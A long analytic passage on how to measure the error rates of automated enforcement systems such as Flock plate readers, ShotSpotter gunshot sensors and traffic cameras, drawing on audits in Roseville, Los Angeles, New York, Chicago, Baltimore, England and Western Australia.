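Visits to cleared places can find individual errors or help estimate how many there are. A visit to find errors is worthwhile if the harm from one missed error is greater than the cost of a visit divided by the chance of finding an error. With hydrovac holes at $250 each and lead pipes at 4 percent of homes, finding one lead pipe costs $6,250 on average. Many people would think that cheap, since lead can permanently harm a child's development. If only one home in 1,000 had lead, each pipe would cost $250,000 to find, and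 the money would probably protect more children if spent elsewhere.

Visiting random properties to find undeclared pools in France makes no financial sense. The €40 million expected from 120,000 owners comes to about €330 each, and a first bill can cover up to four years of tax. If a visit cost €60 and one in 200 properties cleared by the software had an undeclared pool, the authority would spend €12,000 to find each one. But 400 random visits would cost only €24,000, less than a thousandth of what the program has cost, and could rule out that the software is missing pools at several percent of properties.

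The consequences of a false alarm also matter. In France, a false alarm takes a few minutes of an official's time if the official catches it. In Flint, it meant a $2,500 excavation in someone's yard. For farmers, it could mean a delayed or reduced payment, and EU support made up 23 percent of average farm income in 2020. France can therefore use a much looser setting than the other two.

Under the US pipe rule, inspections cost small water systems more per pipe than large ones. If each inspection costs $250, a town with 1,000 pipes in its pool would pay $50,000 for 200 inspections, or $50 per pipe in the pool. A city with 60,000 would pay $96,000 for 384 inspections, or $1.60 per pipe. If the city found no lead, it could still have about 470 lead pipes on file as safe. Doubling the sample would halve that number and cost another $96,000, about as much as replacing 19 pipes.

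## Officers sent to follow up alerts

Police have to respond to many alerts anyway, so their findings let a department check the system's alerts at almost no extra cost. A dispatcher compares a plate with its photograph, or a patrol searches a street for shell casings, and someone records the result. Over a year this can cover thousands of alerts, far more than most inspection programs could afford to check. Because officers follow up only alerts, the results can help measure a system's precision (the share of its alerts that are correct) but not its detection rate (the share of real cases it detects). The accuracy of the results also depends on how well officers search and record what they find.

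### Misread plates in Roseville

Roseville, a suburb of Sacramento, California, began using Flock's cameras in 2021. Its police department later analyzed 1,427 alerts that the cameras sent in 2023 and 2024 for stolen cars and cars linked to felonies. The department reports that the software misread the license plate in 1,011 of them, or 71 percent, and matched it correctly in the other 416. It also says that none of the misreads led to a stop or an arrest.

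The department requires these steps before a stop:

1. A dispatcher compares the photograph with the plate on the hot list.
2. The dispatcher asks the agency that listed the plate whether it still wants the car.
3. If the plate seems to match, officers search the area where the camera saw it.
4. An officer looks at the plate on the car itself.
5. The officer reads the number aloud to the dispatcher.
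6. Officers may stop the car only once the department has confirmed that there is still an active criminal violation.

Calling the other agency can reveal that the owner recently got the car back, and looking at the plate itself lets the officer check it without relying on the camera.

The department hasn't published how many alerts failed at each step. Its 416 "correct matches" seem to be alerts where the plate matched an entry on the list, and some entries may have been out of date. If a tenth were, 26 percent of the alerts pointed to a wanted car, rather than 29 percent.

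The claim of zero wrongful stops is plausible, because an officer who follows the steps has to read the plate twice before acting, but it comes from the department's own records. The Davis Vanguard, a California news site summarizing a Business Insider investigation, says more cautiously that the department was not aware of any wrongful stops or arrests. The figure also covers only Roseville police, and officers from other agencies can come across the same cars whose plates were misread.

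Flock's software kept reading the 9 on one man's license plate as an 8. According to Slashdot's *How Accurate Are Flock's AI-Powered License-Reading Cameras?*, a Sacramento officer said in the summer of 2024 that the cameras had sent six false alerts for his car. The man agreed to take off his plate cover, but the alerts continued, and a dispatch supervisor in Roseville wrote that by then they had the plate memorized. Jalopnik's *Flock Cameras In This California Town Are Only Getting License Plates Right* raises the possibility that someone will later steal this car. The alert would then be correct, but the dispatchers would have learned to ignore it.

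The department counts six alerts about one car as six errors, although they all have the same cause. The 1,011 misreads therefore involved fewer than 1,011 cars, and a few plates may account for many of them. Along with the number of alerts, which shows how much work the errors make for dispatchers, Roseville could publish the number of different plates, which shows how many drivers are at risk of a wrongful stop.

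That work is manageable in Roseville, which received about two alerts a day. A department that receives hundreds a day might find it hard to look at every photograph and call every agency before the car drives away.

### Flock's reply

Flock told Business Insider that Roseville's installation was unusual. The city wanted to avoid photographing drivers' faces, so its cameras capture only the backs of cars. Flock also said that the hardware was older and that the cameras were higher up and farther from traffic than it recommends.

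This is a reasonable objection to applying Roseville's 71 percent to other cities, but it doesn't make the figure wrong for Roseville. Flock has not published a comparable figure for a standard installation. Even with better cameras, most alerts could still be false, because so few passing cars are wanted.

The company and the city could test the explanation without waiting for more alerts, because they can check the software's reading of any passing plate. They could put a new camera at the recommended height beside an old one, pick 300 images at random from each, and have people read the plates. If the old camera misread 25 percent of plates and the new one 7 percent, a sample of that size would easily show the difference.

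Flock also says Roseville's cameras have improved significantly since 2024. The department hasn't confirmed this, because its figures for 2025 and 2026 are incomplete. In April 2025 a police supervisor wrote to Flock that 16 of the 17 plates flagged in the previous week were wrong. If 71 percent of alerts were still wrong on average, about one week in 43 would be that bad by chance, and the supervisor probably wrote because the week was bad, so it doesn't show that the system had become worse. But such a week would be unlikely if the cameras had improved a lot by then, unless a few cars caused most of the errors.

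The police also documented cases in which the cameras failed to identify cars that officers were trying to find, including ones connected with mailbox burglaries and a break-in at a deli. They discovered these misses because they had other reasons to think the cars had passed a camera. The cases can't be used to calculate a miss rate, since nobody knows how many other wanted cars passed unnoticed.

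### What "96 percent accurate" means

Several news stories compare Roseville's result with Flock's claim that its cameras read more than 96 percent of license plate characters correctly in optimal conditions. That figure is for single characters, but a plate reading is useful only if every character is right. If each character has a 96 percent chance of being right and errors are independent, a seven-character plate is read correctly 0.96⁷ of the time, or about 75 percent.

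The errors probably aren't independent, because a blurred photograph can spoil several characters at once. A hundred seven-character plates have 700 characters, of which 28 would be wrong at 96 percent accuracy. The number of misread plates depends on how those 28 errors are spread:

| How the 28 errors are spread | Misread plates | Plates fully right |
|---|---|---|
| One on each misread plate | 28 | 72% |
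| Independently | About 25 | About 75% |
| Four on each misread plate | 7 | 93% |
| Seven on each misread plate | 4 | 96% |

Flock has also stated in litigation that its cameras accurately capture 93 of every 100 whole plates, according to *Did Flock misread license plates in 71% of police alerts?*, a blog post by Red Banyan, a public relations firm that advises technology companies. The table shows that this could be consistent with reading 96 percent of characters correctly, if misread plates had four wrong characters on average. The accuracy per character could also be nearer 99 percent, which still fits Flock's "more than 96." Flock has not published how it tested either figure, so nobody outside the company can tell which is right.

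Both numbers exclude other errors, such as missed plates and wrong states. Flock says its cameras detect more than 98 percent of passing plates and identify the right state for more than 97 percent. Red Banyan multiplied these two rates by the 75 percent and estimated that about 71 percent of plates are fully read with the right state. That result is unrelated to the 71 percent of alerts that were wrong in Roseville, because a misread plate causes an alert only if the wrong characters are on the hot list.

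A third figure from Flock does concern alerts. The company's website says only nine of every million alerts it sends to police are flagged as inaccurate, a claim the trade magazine Security Management could not verify. Like the chief executive's figure of fewer than one in a million, this can only be a count of complaints. At nine errors per million, a city would need about 112 million alerts to reach Roseville's 1,011 misreads. Roseville probably complained more than most departments do. It has reported problems to Flock dozens of times and meets with the company twice a month.

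### Correct readings of an outdated list in Los Angeles

A plate reader can also send police after the wrong car even when it reads the plate correctly. The LAPD Office of the Inspector General's *Review of the Department's ALPR System and Use in the Field* (2026) covers August and September 2025. In 161 cases, officers confirmed that the plate matched the hot list, but further investigation showed that the car was not stolen. Another 337 alerts led police to recover stolen vehicles.

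The inspector general cites slow record updates as an example of how this happens. California's state database, like the national one, keeps a stolen car listed until the agency that entered it removes it, and entries in the county sheriff's own list have no automatic expiry date. Manual entries by the Los Angeles police expire after three days. An early expiry date prevents outdated alerts, but police may then drive past a car that is still missing without getting an alert. The review doesn't include a count of the 161 cases by cause.

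Much of the press coverage treated these figures as an error rate. Dividing 161 by the total of 161 and 337 gives 32 percent, which Red Banyan reports as about one in three alerts being false. But the 498 cases are a small part of what the inspector general looked at. The department supplied about 50,180 alerts, and they involved only 5,911 different plates, because several patrol cars at the same scene each get an alert for the same car. The review lists these outcomes:

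| Outcome | Number |
|---|---|
| No action, or none entered | 4,575 |
| Match confirmed, but the action entered was wrong or inconsistent | 1,182 |
| Stolen vehicle recovered | 337 |
| Vehicle not stolen | 161 |
| Stop that led to an arrest | 68 |
| Stolen plate found on a vehicle not reported stolen | 24 |

The numbers add up to 6,347, more than the number of plates, so some cases must appear more than once. The software lets an officer choose only one outcome, even when the officer both recovers a car and arrests its driver. If the officer chooses nothing, the software enters "no action taken." The LAPD Office of the Inspector General warns that the data are not a complete or accurate measure of what officers did.

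The share of cars found not to be stolen therefore depends heavily on the denominator. It is 32 percent of the 498 cases, 27 percent if the arrests and stolen plates also count as correct alerts, and under 3 percent of all 5,911 plates. None of these is an error rate for the list, because nobody knows how many of the cars on which officers took no action were really wanted. Officers often took no action because they were busy with something else or could not safely turn around. The lowest figure would be right only if all of those cars were wanted, and the other two only if those cars would have turned out like the ones officers did investigate.

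The department could check this without sending officers out. Its round-the-clock stolen-vehicle records unit could pick 300 of the no-action plates at random and ask the agencies that listed them whether each car was still missing on the day of the alert. If 30 of the cars were no longer missing, about 10 percent of the no-action entries were out of date, give or take 3 percentage points. That would mean roughly 460 more outdated alerts in two months.

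The coverage also blamed the wrong company. In *One California town found Flock's license plate cameras were wrong*, Sims cites the 161 cases in a story about Flock's accuracy and says that police let their contract with Flock expire after the review. But the outcomes came only from Axon cameras built into about 1,500 patrol cars. They did not cover the cars' roof cameras, which Motorola supplies, or Flock's cameras in Los Angeles, which are on poles. The mix-up is understandable, because officers use Flock's application to search Axon's images. Flock's three-year agreement with the police ran until June 2026, the month before the inspector general published the review.

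Sims also writes that police pulled over 161 innocent people, and 404 Media's *LAPD Regularly Pulled Over Innocent People* gives a similar account of the review. Some of the drivers were surely stopped, but the inspector general doesn't report how many, and officers can sometimes learn from the computer in their car that a vehicle is no longer wanted.

The stops that did happen could have been dangerous. In 46 of the 68 stops that ended in an arrest, officers used high-risk tactics, which involve calling for backup, drawing weapons and ordering people out of the car. Until someone checks the entry, officers can't tell an innocent driver whose plate is still on the list from a real suspect. Department policy requires only that officers try to verify an alert before a stop.

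The Los Angeles figures can't be compared with Roseville's, because the Los Angeles review gives no count of misreads, while Roseville counted misreads but published nothing on outdated entries. The Institute for Justice has collected at least 27 cases of drivers whom police held at gunpoint or jailed after plate reader errors. According to Red Banyan's summary of the institute's count, the machine caused the error in only about a third. These cases reached a court or a newspaper, so the proportion may differ among ordinary stops, but they suggest that most mistaken stops would still happen with better cameras.

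### Gunshot alerts in New York

An officer can still read a license plate a minute after the alert, but a gunshot is over before anyone arrives, so the officer has to judge from the evidence it left behind.

The New York City Comptroller, the city's chief auditor, examined this evidence for ShotSpotter in 2024. Police treat an alert as a confirmed shooting if they find a gun, ballistic evidence such as shell casings, or video, or if there is an eyewitness, a victim, an arrest or a 911 call that reports a shooting. They call it unfounded if they conclude that the noise was something else, such as firecrackers. If they can't tell, the alert is unconfirmed. In June 2023 the results were:

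| Outcome | Alerts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | 122 | 13% |
| Unfounded | 47 | 5% |
| Unconfirmed | 771 | 82% |
| Total | 940 | 100% |

The confirmed share ranged from 8 to 20 percent in the eight months the auditors sampled. They picked the months by hand and say the results can't be projected to other periods.

Missing evidence does not prove that nobody fired, as the police department and the company behind ShotSpotter point out, though critics often treat every alert that police didn't confirm as a false alarm. A revolver keeps its casings in the cylinder. Someone who shoots from a car may drive off with the casings inside, and other shooters pick them up. Casings also roll into drains and long grass, and witnesses may refuse to talk to police. New York's contract accepts a location within 25 meters of the shot, so an officer may have to search nearly 2,000 square meters of street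 and yards, often in the dark.

Precision in June could therefore have been anywhere from 13 percent, if none of the unconfirmed alerts was a shot, to 95 percent, if all of them were. The audit's estimate of lost time is uncertain for the same reason. Its total of 426.9 hours for the month combines the time officers spent on unfounded and unconfirmed alerts, but only 15.7 of those hours went to alerts that police had judged to be something other than gunfire.

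But the department's argument doesn't show that the unconfirmed alerts were shots, either. If they all were, officers confirmed only 122 of 893 shootings, about one in seven, even though a single 911 call was enough to confirm one. The department also said later investigation confirms some alerts that officers could not confirm at the time, but it doesn't track how often. Later evidence would have to confirm 122 of the 771 unconfirmed alerts to double the confirmed share.

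### Using 911 calls to narrow the range

The two-observer method for counting passengers at a bus door can narrow this range. One "observer" is the residents who call 911, and the other is the officers who look for casings, video and other evidence. For June 2023 the audit reports that 89 of the 122 confirmed alerts had a 911 call and 33 did not, so officers must have confirmed those 33 some other way. The missing number is how many of the 89 had other evidence as well. Here is what three possible answers would imply:

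| Alerts with both a call and other evidence | Estimated real shootings | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 138 | 15% |
| 20 | 236 | 25% |
| 5 | 676 | 72% |

In the second row, officers found other evidence at 20 of the 89 places from which someone had called, or 22 percent. If they find it equally often at shootings where nobody calls, the 53 alerts with such evidence (20 with a call and 33 without) are 22 percent of all the shootings, and the total is about 236 (53 × 89 / 20).

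The method has two weaknesses. Callers may mistake firecrackers for gunfire, as the sensors do, which makes the estimate too high. A long burst of shots is also more likely to wake the neighbors and to leave casings, which makes the estimate too low. The estimate would still be better than a range of 13 to 95 percent, and the department could probably calculate it from records it already has.

Alerts can be worth answering even if most are false. The audit's best evidence for the system is the 33 confirmed shootings that had no 911 call, since police might never have heard of them otherwise. Officers also arrived an average of 1 minute 38 seconds sooner for alerts than for 911 calls about outdoor shots. The department argues that the real gain is larger because people hesitate before they call, a delay that is hard to doubt but that nobody can measure.

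However, the 426.9 hours come to about 13 hours for each of the 33 shootings, or 26 if two officers answered each alert. The department said it uses officers who are already on patrol and pays no overtime, but those officers aren't available elsewhere while they search.

### How New York's contract scores the system

The comptroller's main criticism was of the way the contract measures performance. Since 2022, ShotSpotter has had to reach 90 percent by this formula:

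Score = alerts / (alerts + missed shootings + shootings wrongly dismissed as other noise)

In Manhattan in February 2022, the company sent 105 alerts. Police told it about 25 shootings that the sensors had missed and 5 that the system or its reviewers had dismissed. The score was 105 / 135, or 78 percent. False alarms raise this score, because every alert counts as a success. If the company had sent another 165 alerts for firecrackers that month, it would have scored 270 / 300, or 90 percent, and met its target.

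The formula also counts every alert, whether or not police confirm a shooting, but it counts a miss only if they do. In 2022, Manhattan had 1,518 alerts and 213 confirmed shootings without an alert, for a score of 88 percent. If police confirmed between 8 and 20 percent of Manhattan's alerts, as they did citywide in the sampled months, the system would have sent alerts for between 121 and 304 confirmed shootings. Its detection rate for confirmed shootings would then be between 36 and 59 percent. Durham's rate of 50 percent falls within that range, though Durham counted only shootings in which someone was hit.

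The auditors sampled July 2022 because it had the worst contract score of the fiscal year. It also had the highest share of confirmed alerts among the eight months they looked at. Perhaps more people fired guns that month, so the system had more shots to miss and more of its alerts were real. If so, the contract penalized the company for a month when its alerts were unusually useful.

The comptroller recommended that the department not renew the contract in December 2024 without a more thorough evaluation. The department refused, saying that it could not do one in time and that losing the system might endanger the public. It also complained that the auditors had not recommended a better standard. That complaint was fair, because judging the system only by the share of confirmed alerts would penalize the company whenever a shooter picks up the casings. The department renewed the contract that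 December for three years, so the decision will come up again in late 2027.

### Chicago's 2021 review

Chicago's Office of Inspector General had reached a similar result three years earlier in *The Chicago Police Department's Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (2021). The office examined 50,176 alerts from January 2020 through May 2021, all of which the company's reviewers had classified as probable gunshots. Police records showed that officers found evidence of a gun-related crime in response to 4,556 of them, or 9.1 percent.

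Another 8,346 alerts had no recorded outcome. Leaving them out raises the share to 10.9 percent. An earlier count by the MacArthur Justice Center, a legal group that opposed the system, used records from an overlapping period and put the share at about 11 percent. Both counts used the city's outcome codes, so their agreement shows that the totals were added up correctly but is little evidence of how many alerts were real.

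Chicago's 9 percent and New York's 13 percent aren't directly comparable because they measure different things. In New York, a 911 call is enough to confirm a shooting, while Chicago's inspector general counted only evidence of a gun crime. A shot that a neighbor reported but that left no trace would count only in New York.

The inspector general concluded that the police data did not support the claim that alerts are an effective way to develop evidence of gun crime, and added that poor record-keeping might be part of the reason. This does not mean that nine in ten alerts were false. Police answered that the system had detected hundreds of shootings that nobody would otherwise have reported.

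The review also found that some officers had given the frequency of past alerts in an area as part of their reason for stopping or searching someone there. If many of those alerts were false, the errors affected people who had nothing to do with any particular alert, a harm that a count of confirmed alerts leaves out. Chicago stopped using ShotSpotter in September 2024.

### The company's 97 percent

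ShotSpotter's maker, now called SoundThinking, has advertised 97 percent accuracy across all its customers, with false alarms making up less than 0.5 percent of alerts. The company counts every alert as correct unless a customer reports an error, so nearly all of New York's 771 unconfirmed alerts would count as correct.

The company paid a consulting firm, Edgeworth Analytics, to check the figure in 2021. Edgeworth confirmed it from the company's records of reported errors, and acknowledged that the result depended on customers' reports. It also found no sign that customers who reported problems more readily had lower accuracy, which is some reassurance that the figure isn't inflated by customers who don't bother to report errors. The test doesn't address alerts that even a diligent officer can't classify, because no customer can report those as errors.

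The New York audit allows a rough check of the advertised 0.5 percent error rate. In June 2023, officers judged 47 of 940 alerts to be unfounded, or 5 percent, ten times the advertised rate. Police had decided that the noise in these cases was something other than gunfire, not merely that evidence was missing. One month in one city isn't enough to refute an average for all customers, and officers may sometimes be wrong about firecrackers. Either New York had an unusually high error rate, or many departments don't report such errors to the company.

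### Studies that matched alerts to other records

Researchers who link alerts to 911 calls face the same ambiguity as the police. In *The Geography, Incidence, and Underreporting of Gun Violence*, Carr and Doleac (2016) found that only about 12 percent of the gunfire incidents in ShotSpotter data from Washington, D.C., and Oakland, California, led to a 911 call about shots. They concluded that people report very little of the gunfire around them.

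Like the 1996 estimate for Dallas, this estimate counts every alert as a real shot. The same data could support a study of underreporting or of false alarms, depending on which source the researcher trusts. In New York, 73 percent of confirmed alerts had a 911 call, but this doesn't show which source is right, because the call was often what confirmed the alert.

*Gunshot Detection Technology Effect on Gun Violence in Kansas City, Missouri* (Piza, Hatten and colleagues, 2024) avoided the problem by comparing the area with sensors to similar places without them, instead of classifying single alerts. Police collected more ballistic evidence where there were sensors, so at least some alerts led officers to real gunfire that they would otherwise have missed. The study found no reduction in shootings. It can't show what share of alerts were real, since a system with many false alarms could also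 lead police to more casings.

A department could learn more about its unconfirmed alerts by choosing 100 at random each month and sending someone back to search in daylight with a metal detector. If New York had done this in June 2023 and found fresh casings at 15 of the 100 places, about 116 of the 771 unconfirmed alerts would probably have come from real shots, and the confirmed share would have risen from 13 to about 25 percent. That would still be a minimum, because the second search can't find casings that a shooter took away.

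The department could also measure how often its first searches find casings that are there. A supervisor could leave marked casings at 40 places and send patrols there as if an alert had come in. If patrols found them at 12 of the 40, an ordinary search would find casings about 30 percent of the time when there are any. If patrols then found casings after 60 alerts in a month, that would imply about 200 shootings that left casings. Unlike test shots, this would not frighten anyone, but the officers would have to believe the alerts were real, or they would search harder than usual.

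## Human review and appeals of camera tickets

A person usually has to approve a camera ticket before the city mails it. The reviewer sees only what the camera recorded, whereas officers who answer gunshot alerts can search the street.

### What a reviewer can see

In New York, reviewers watch a video to rule out permitted reasons for being in a bus lane. Drivers may enter one to make the next right turn, reach a driveway within 200 feet, drop someone off quickly or avoid an ambulance. Each fixed bus lane site has one camera aimed at license plates and another that shows the surrounding street, according to the New York City Department of Transportation's *New York City Bus Lane Camera Enforcement* (2024).

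This review removes many false alarms. In 2022 and 2023, the fixed cameras recorded 36.1 million events, many of them legal turns. After the camera contractor and the city's technicians processed the events, the city sent tickets for 1.25 million of them, or 3.5 percent.

Reviewers are much worse at catching errors that the video doesn't show, such as an overlooked parking sign behind the camera. They also usually know that the software has classified the car as a violator, which can sway their judgment.

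Reviewers may also have little time. New York issues more than 40,000 tickets a day from cameras of all kinds, according to NBC New York's *MTA's A.I. bus cameras issue thousands of mistaken parking violations*. The transportation department says a person reviews every ticket but declined to say how many reviewers it has. At one minute per ticket, the work would take about 95 people on seven-hour shifts. If 16 people worked the same shifts, they would have about ten seconds per ticket.

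### Reviewers who follow the machine

Automation bias is psychologists' term for the tendency to accept a machine's answer too readily. In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) had students monitor gauges in a simulated cockpit. Some had a computer aid that pointed out events needing a response, and the researchers told them that the aid could be wrong but the gauges were always right. When the aid failed to mention an event, these students responded correctly 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for students without one. When the aid gave an instruction that the gauges contradicted, students followed it about 65 percent of the time.

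Experts are also susceptible to automation bias. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were correct, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
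| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

The gap includes both the help from good suggestions and the harm from bad ones, so it overstates the harm. Judging whether a car is in a bus lane is also easier than rating a mammogram, so ticket reviewers may be less likely than these radiologists to accept a wrong verdict. But ticket reviewers work faster, and they see fewer wrong verdicts, so they have less reason to be suspicious.

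An agency can't judge its reviewers by how often they agree with the software. Suppose the software proposes 1,000 tickets, 30 of them wrong, and a reviewer approves all the correct ones but catches only 12 of the wrong ones. The other 18 go to drivers who did nothing wrong, yet the reviewer has agreed with the software 98.8 percent of the time. Someone who approved every ticket without looking would have agreed 100 percent of the time.

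A better test is to add cases with known answers. An officer could photograph 50 legally parked cars, note the signs on the street, and have a supervisor add the photos to the reviewers' queue as if the software had flagged them. If reviewers approved tickets for 20, they would be missing about 40 percent of such errors. The agency could also mix flagged cars with unflagged ones and hide which were which, so that reviewers had to decide for themselves.

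### New York's bus cameras

The roughly 3,800 mistaken bus camera tickets of 2024 all came from two routes, the M79 in Manhattan and the Bx35 in the Bronx. NBC New York reports the figure as a number of vehicles, but Rose (2025), in *Transit systems turn to AI-powered cameras to catch drivers*, a report for NPR, counts tickets, with about 800 from a programming error and about 3,000 sent during what should have been a warning period. Tickets are probably the right unit, because one driver, George Han, received about ten.

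Each camera sits inside a bus's windshield and records the plates of cars stopped in the lane, while GPS records the location. Under the procedure that the New York City Department of Transportation described for 2022 and 2023, the city could issue a ticket only if two buses recorded the same car in the same place at least five minutes apart. This protects drivers who stop briefly to let someone out, but not a driver who parks all morning in a legal space that the software treats as a bus lane, because the second bus has the same software and makes the same mistake.

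That is roughly what happened on East 79th Street. Legal parking zones interrupt the bus lane there, and the MTA, which runs the buses, said that nobody had programmed the cameras to exempt cars parked in those zones. The remaining 3,000 or so tickets went out during the first 60 days of enforcement, when drivers should have received only warnings. Many of those drivers may have blocked the lane, so the records of their violations may have been accurate even though they should not have been fined.

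By the MTA's account, then, these weren't errors in recognizing plates or cars. They belong to the second and third rows below, and an agency needs different evidence to find each kind:

| Kind of error | Example | Evidence that can reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition | The software reads an 8 as a B | A closer look at the image |
| Map | The software treats a legal parking space as a bus lane | A visit to the street or an accurate curb map |
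| Rule | The system sends a fine during a warning period | The date on which fines were due to start |

An MTA spokesman blamed the tickets to legally parked cars on a programming error by the vendor, Hayden AI. Charley Territo, a Hayden executive, told Rose that the problems "had nothing to do with the AI or the technology" and were "a configuration issue." He is right in the narrow sense that better image recognition would not have helped. But the configuration determines which cars the system treats as violators, so a test that leaves it out is weak evidence of whether drivers deserve their tickets.

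The city's reviewers should have caught at least some of the errors. Another driver, Johnatan Cuji, pointed out that the photograph on his own ticket showed his car short of the line where the bus lane began. The transportation department declined to say how its reviewers had missed hundreds of such cases. They may have trusted the software or not known the parking rules on that block. No reviewer could have recognized the warning period from a video, but a computer could have blocked all of those tickets by checking the date.

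Drivers found the errors because they knew where they had parked. Han first contested his tickets in court, without much success, and then went to a local television station. After it ran the story, he received many apologies. The MTA canceled the tickets and promised refunds. Its spokesmen said it normally finds and fixes such glitches during the warning period, but the system sent fines from the start, so drivers had to find the errors instead.

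NBC New York reports that the bus cameras had issued more than 530,000 tickets since 2019, so the known errors come to about 0.7 percent of them. This figure counts only the mistakes the MTA acknowledged on two routes, so it isn't an error rate for the whole program.

### Photographs that contradicted the radar in Baltimore

Review failed in a similar way in Baltimore more than a decade earlier. In 2012 The Baltimore Sun reported on a driver ticketed for going 38 mph in a 25 mph zone. A police officer had approved the ticket even though its two photographs showed the car waiting at a red light with its brake lights on, and a short video showed that it didn't move.

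This reviewer had independent evidence, because the speed came from radar and the pictures came from a camera. A car traveling at 38 mph moves about 28 feet in half a second. If two photographs taken half a second apart show that a truck moved only 18 feet, its speed was about 25 mph, whatever the radar recorded. The Sun's reporters used this kind of calculation to show that other tickets were wrong too. Reviewers who only confirm that the plate is legible will miss errors that the pictures could reveal.

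Baltimore officials had said that only about a quarter of 1 percent of speed camera tickets were wrong. They hired a consulting firm, URS, to audit the system as it had operated in 2012, and URS put the error rate at more than 10 percent. The city received that result in 2013 but did not disclose it, and the public learned of it when The Sun obtained the audit in early 2014. Baltimore had sent roughly 700,000 tickets in a year, so a 10 percent error rate would mean about 70,000 wrong ones. The city stopped using the cameras in 2013 and started a new program with different equipment in 2017.

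### A dashcam on an English motorway

The photographs did not help with variable speed limits in England, where the cameras lagged behind the electronic signs. Police decide whether to prosecute, but they depend on data from National Highways, as Primary Ignition's *Westall review finds 154 National Highways cameras in 22 police areas* (2026) explains.

A driver exposed the fault with dashcam footage showing that the camera and the signs did not match. The dashcam was a separate sensor that recorded the sign as the driver saw it, so it was a much more independent check than another look at the official record. Tracy Westall, who led the government's review, wrote that the problem could have stayed undetected without that footage.

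Avon and Somerset police told National Highways about a possible fault on January 25, 2025, but the agency did not order that camera data stop being sent to police until October 17. At the average rate since 2021, the cameras would have produced another 400 to 500 false records in those nine months. Westall identified ten missed opportunities to deal with the problem sooner. *Cover-up, spin and defensiveness do not breed confidence* (Ames, 2026) quotes her list of causes, which includes "limited use of data and evidence" and wrong assumptions about the scale of the problem. A single confirmed mismatch is good reason to compare when all similar signs changed with when their cameras recorded violations, without waiting for more complaints from drivers.

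Auto Express' *154 speed cameras deactivated after drivers are wrongly fined* reports a programmed delay of 17.33 seconds between signs and cameras. The same delay may also have protected drivers who kept speeding just after a limit dropped. These drivers had no reason to report the error, so appeals could never have revealed their cases.

National Highways and the Home Office later found another possible fault from the same 2019 upgrade during testing. Primary Ignition's *Home Office revokes type approval for HADECS3X cameras after 2,650 wrongful activations* (2026) reports that National Highways estimated the chance of the conditions for this fault arising at 0.1 percent or less, and had no evidence that the fault had affected any driver. The Home Office still withdrew the cameras' type approval, which makes their data easier to use as evidence in court, in November 2026. National Highways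 is ending its contract with the supplier, Verra Mobility, to use the cameras for enforcement.

### Speeding cars that never get a ticket

Verra also runs New York's speed cameras, and there the city's human review covers only the events that the company accepts. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Department of Transportation’s Speed Camera* (2024) describes the process:

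1. A camera records a speeding event.
2. Verra's reviewers reject it if it meets one of the city's criteria, such as an unreadable plate or an emergency vehicle.
3. City technicians review the events that Verra accepted, and may reject more.
4. The city mails tickets for the rest.

Verra rejected 36.6 percent of events in 2022 and 41.5 percent in the first half of 2023. City staff could not see the pictures or videos of the rejected events or find out which cameras had recorded them, and Verra deleted the data after 45 days. The city could therefore catch tickets that Verra should have rejected, but it could not identify speeding cars that Verra had missed by rejecting valid events.

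In the first half of 2023, Verra rejected 748,468 events because the car had a missing or temporary plate. It rejected several hundred thousand more because something obscured the plate or the vehicle, such as tape over a digit or another car in the way. Together, these rejections left more than a million speeding events without a ticket. The auditors valued those events at $54 million, which assumes the city would have collected the full $50 fine for each. In 2022 it collected only about $45 per ticket, and drivers who hide their plates are probably less willing to pay than most.

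Anyone who uses tickets to measure speeding would miss these cars. The average fixed site sent 123 tickets a day in 2014 and fewer than 10 in 2022, which the auditors saw as a sign that drivers had slowed down. Hidden plates can't explain most of that drop, since adding back the 36.6 percent that Verra rejected would raise 10 tickets to only about 16. A more serious problem for the comparison is that the city has expanded the program from 20 school zones to 750, and the new sites may have had less speeding from the start.

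The auditors also reviewed 195 rejected events from late 2022 and found that Verra had wrongly rejected 12 and lacked evidence to justify rejecting another 11. Verra had labeled ten of the events as having no vehicle present, but four of those did show one. The company had applied that label to cars in an unexpected lane. A camera in Queens recorded 702 events in December 2022 that led to only 13 tickets, mostly because of the same label.

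The auditors estimated that the problems in their sample represented about $865,500 in lost fines over six weeks, but they said the sample results couldn't be projected to all rejections. That limitation deserves more weight than the estimate, because error rates seem to vary a lot by category. The auditors found one error among 26 supposed emergency vehicles and four among 10 supposedly empty pictures. An estimate for the whole program therefore needs enough checks in each category.

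The comptroller concluded that the city issued tickets accurately, though the evidence for this is limited. The auditors looked at calibration certificates for a sample of 50 cameras, but the audit describes no comparison of the tickets with evidence from outside the camera system. The city agreed to all eight of the comptroller's recommendations, including regular checks on a sample of rejected events.

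### Seatbelt fines in Western Australia

In October 2025 Western Australia began using cameras that look down into cars and detect people not wearing a seatbelt properly. Bunch reports in *AI-camera traffic fines withdrawn after drivers appeal* that the state issued more than 53,000 seatbelt fines in about six months. Drivers appealed 3,381 of them, and the transport department withdrew about 2,050 of those, or roughly 60 percent.

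The state's police and road safety minister, Reece Whitby, said the system worked and the vast majority of fines were accurate, because the department had withdrawn less than 4 percent of them. He was counting as accurate the 50,000 or so fines that nobody appealed.

Drawing on Perth newspapers, Lam Giang (2026) reports in *Hàng nghìn tài xế bị camera AI phạt oan* that department staff check the images before sending a fine and again if the driver asks for a review. If the second check of the same images reverses the first in 60 percent of cases, either the first check was careless or the reviewers considered something else the second time.

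The department seems to have considered more than whether an offence had occurred. Whitby said that it waived some fines because drivers had received several on the same day for the same offence. Many disputed cases involved passengers, especially children who had moved the belt under an arm or behind their back. The WA Government's *Safety cameras* explains that this is still an offence under state law, so a camera could record it correctly and the department could still decide that fining the driver was unfair. One disability support worker faced four fines because a passenger with a neurological disorder wasn't wearing a belt properly. The department cancelled three of them after more than two months.

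Drivers found these problems and supplied the explanations. The state hasn't published how many of the 2,050 withdrawals were for wrong detections, how many for repeated fines and how many out of sympathy, so the total doesn't show how often the cameras or their reviewers misjudged a seatbelt.

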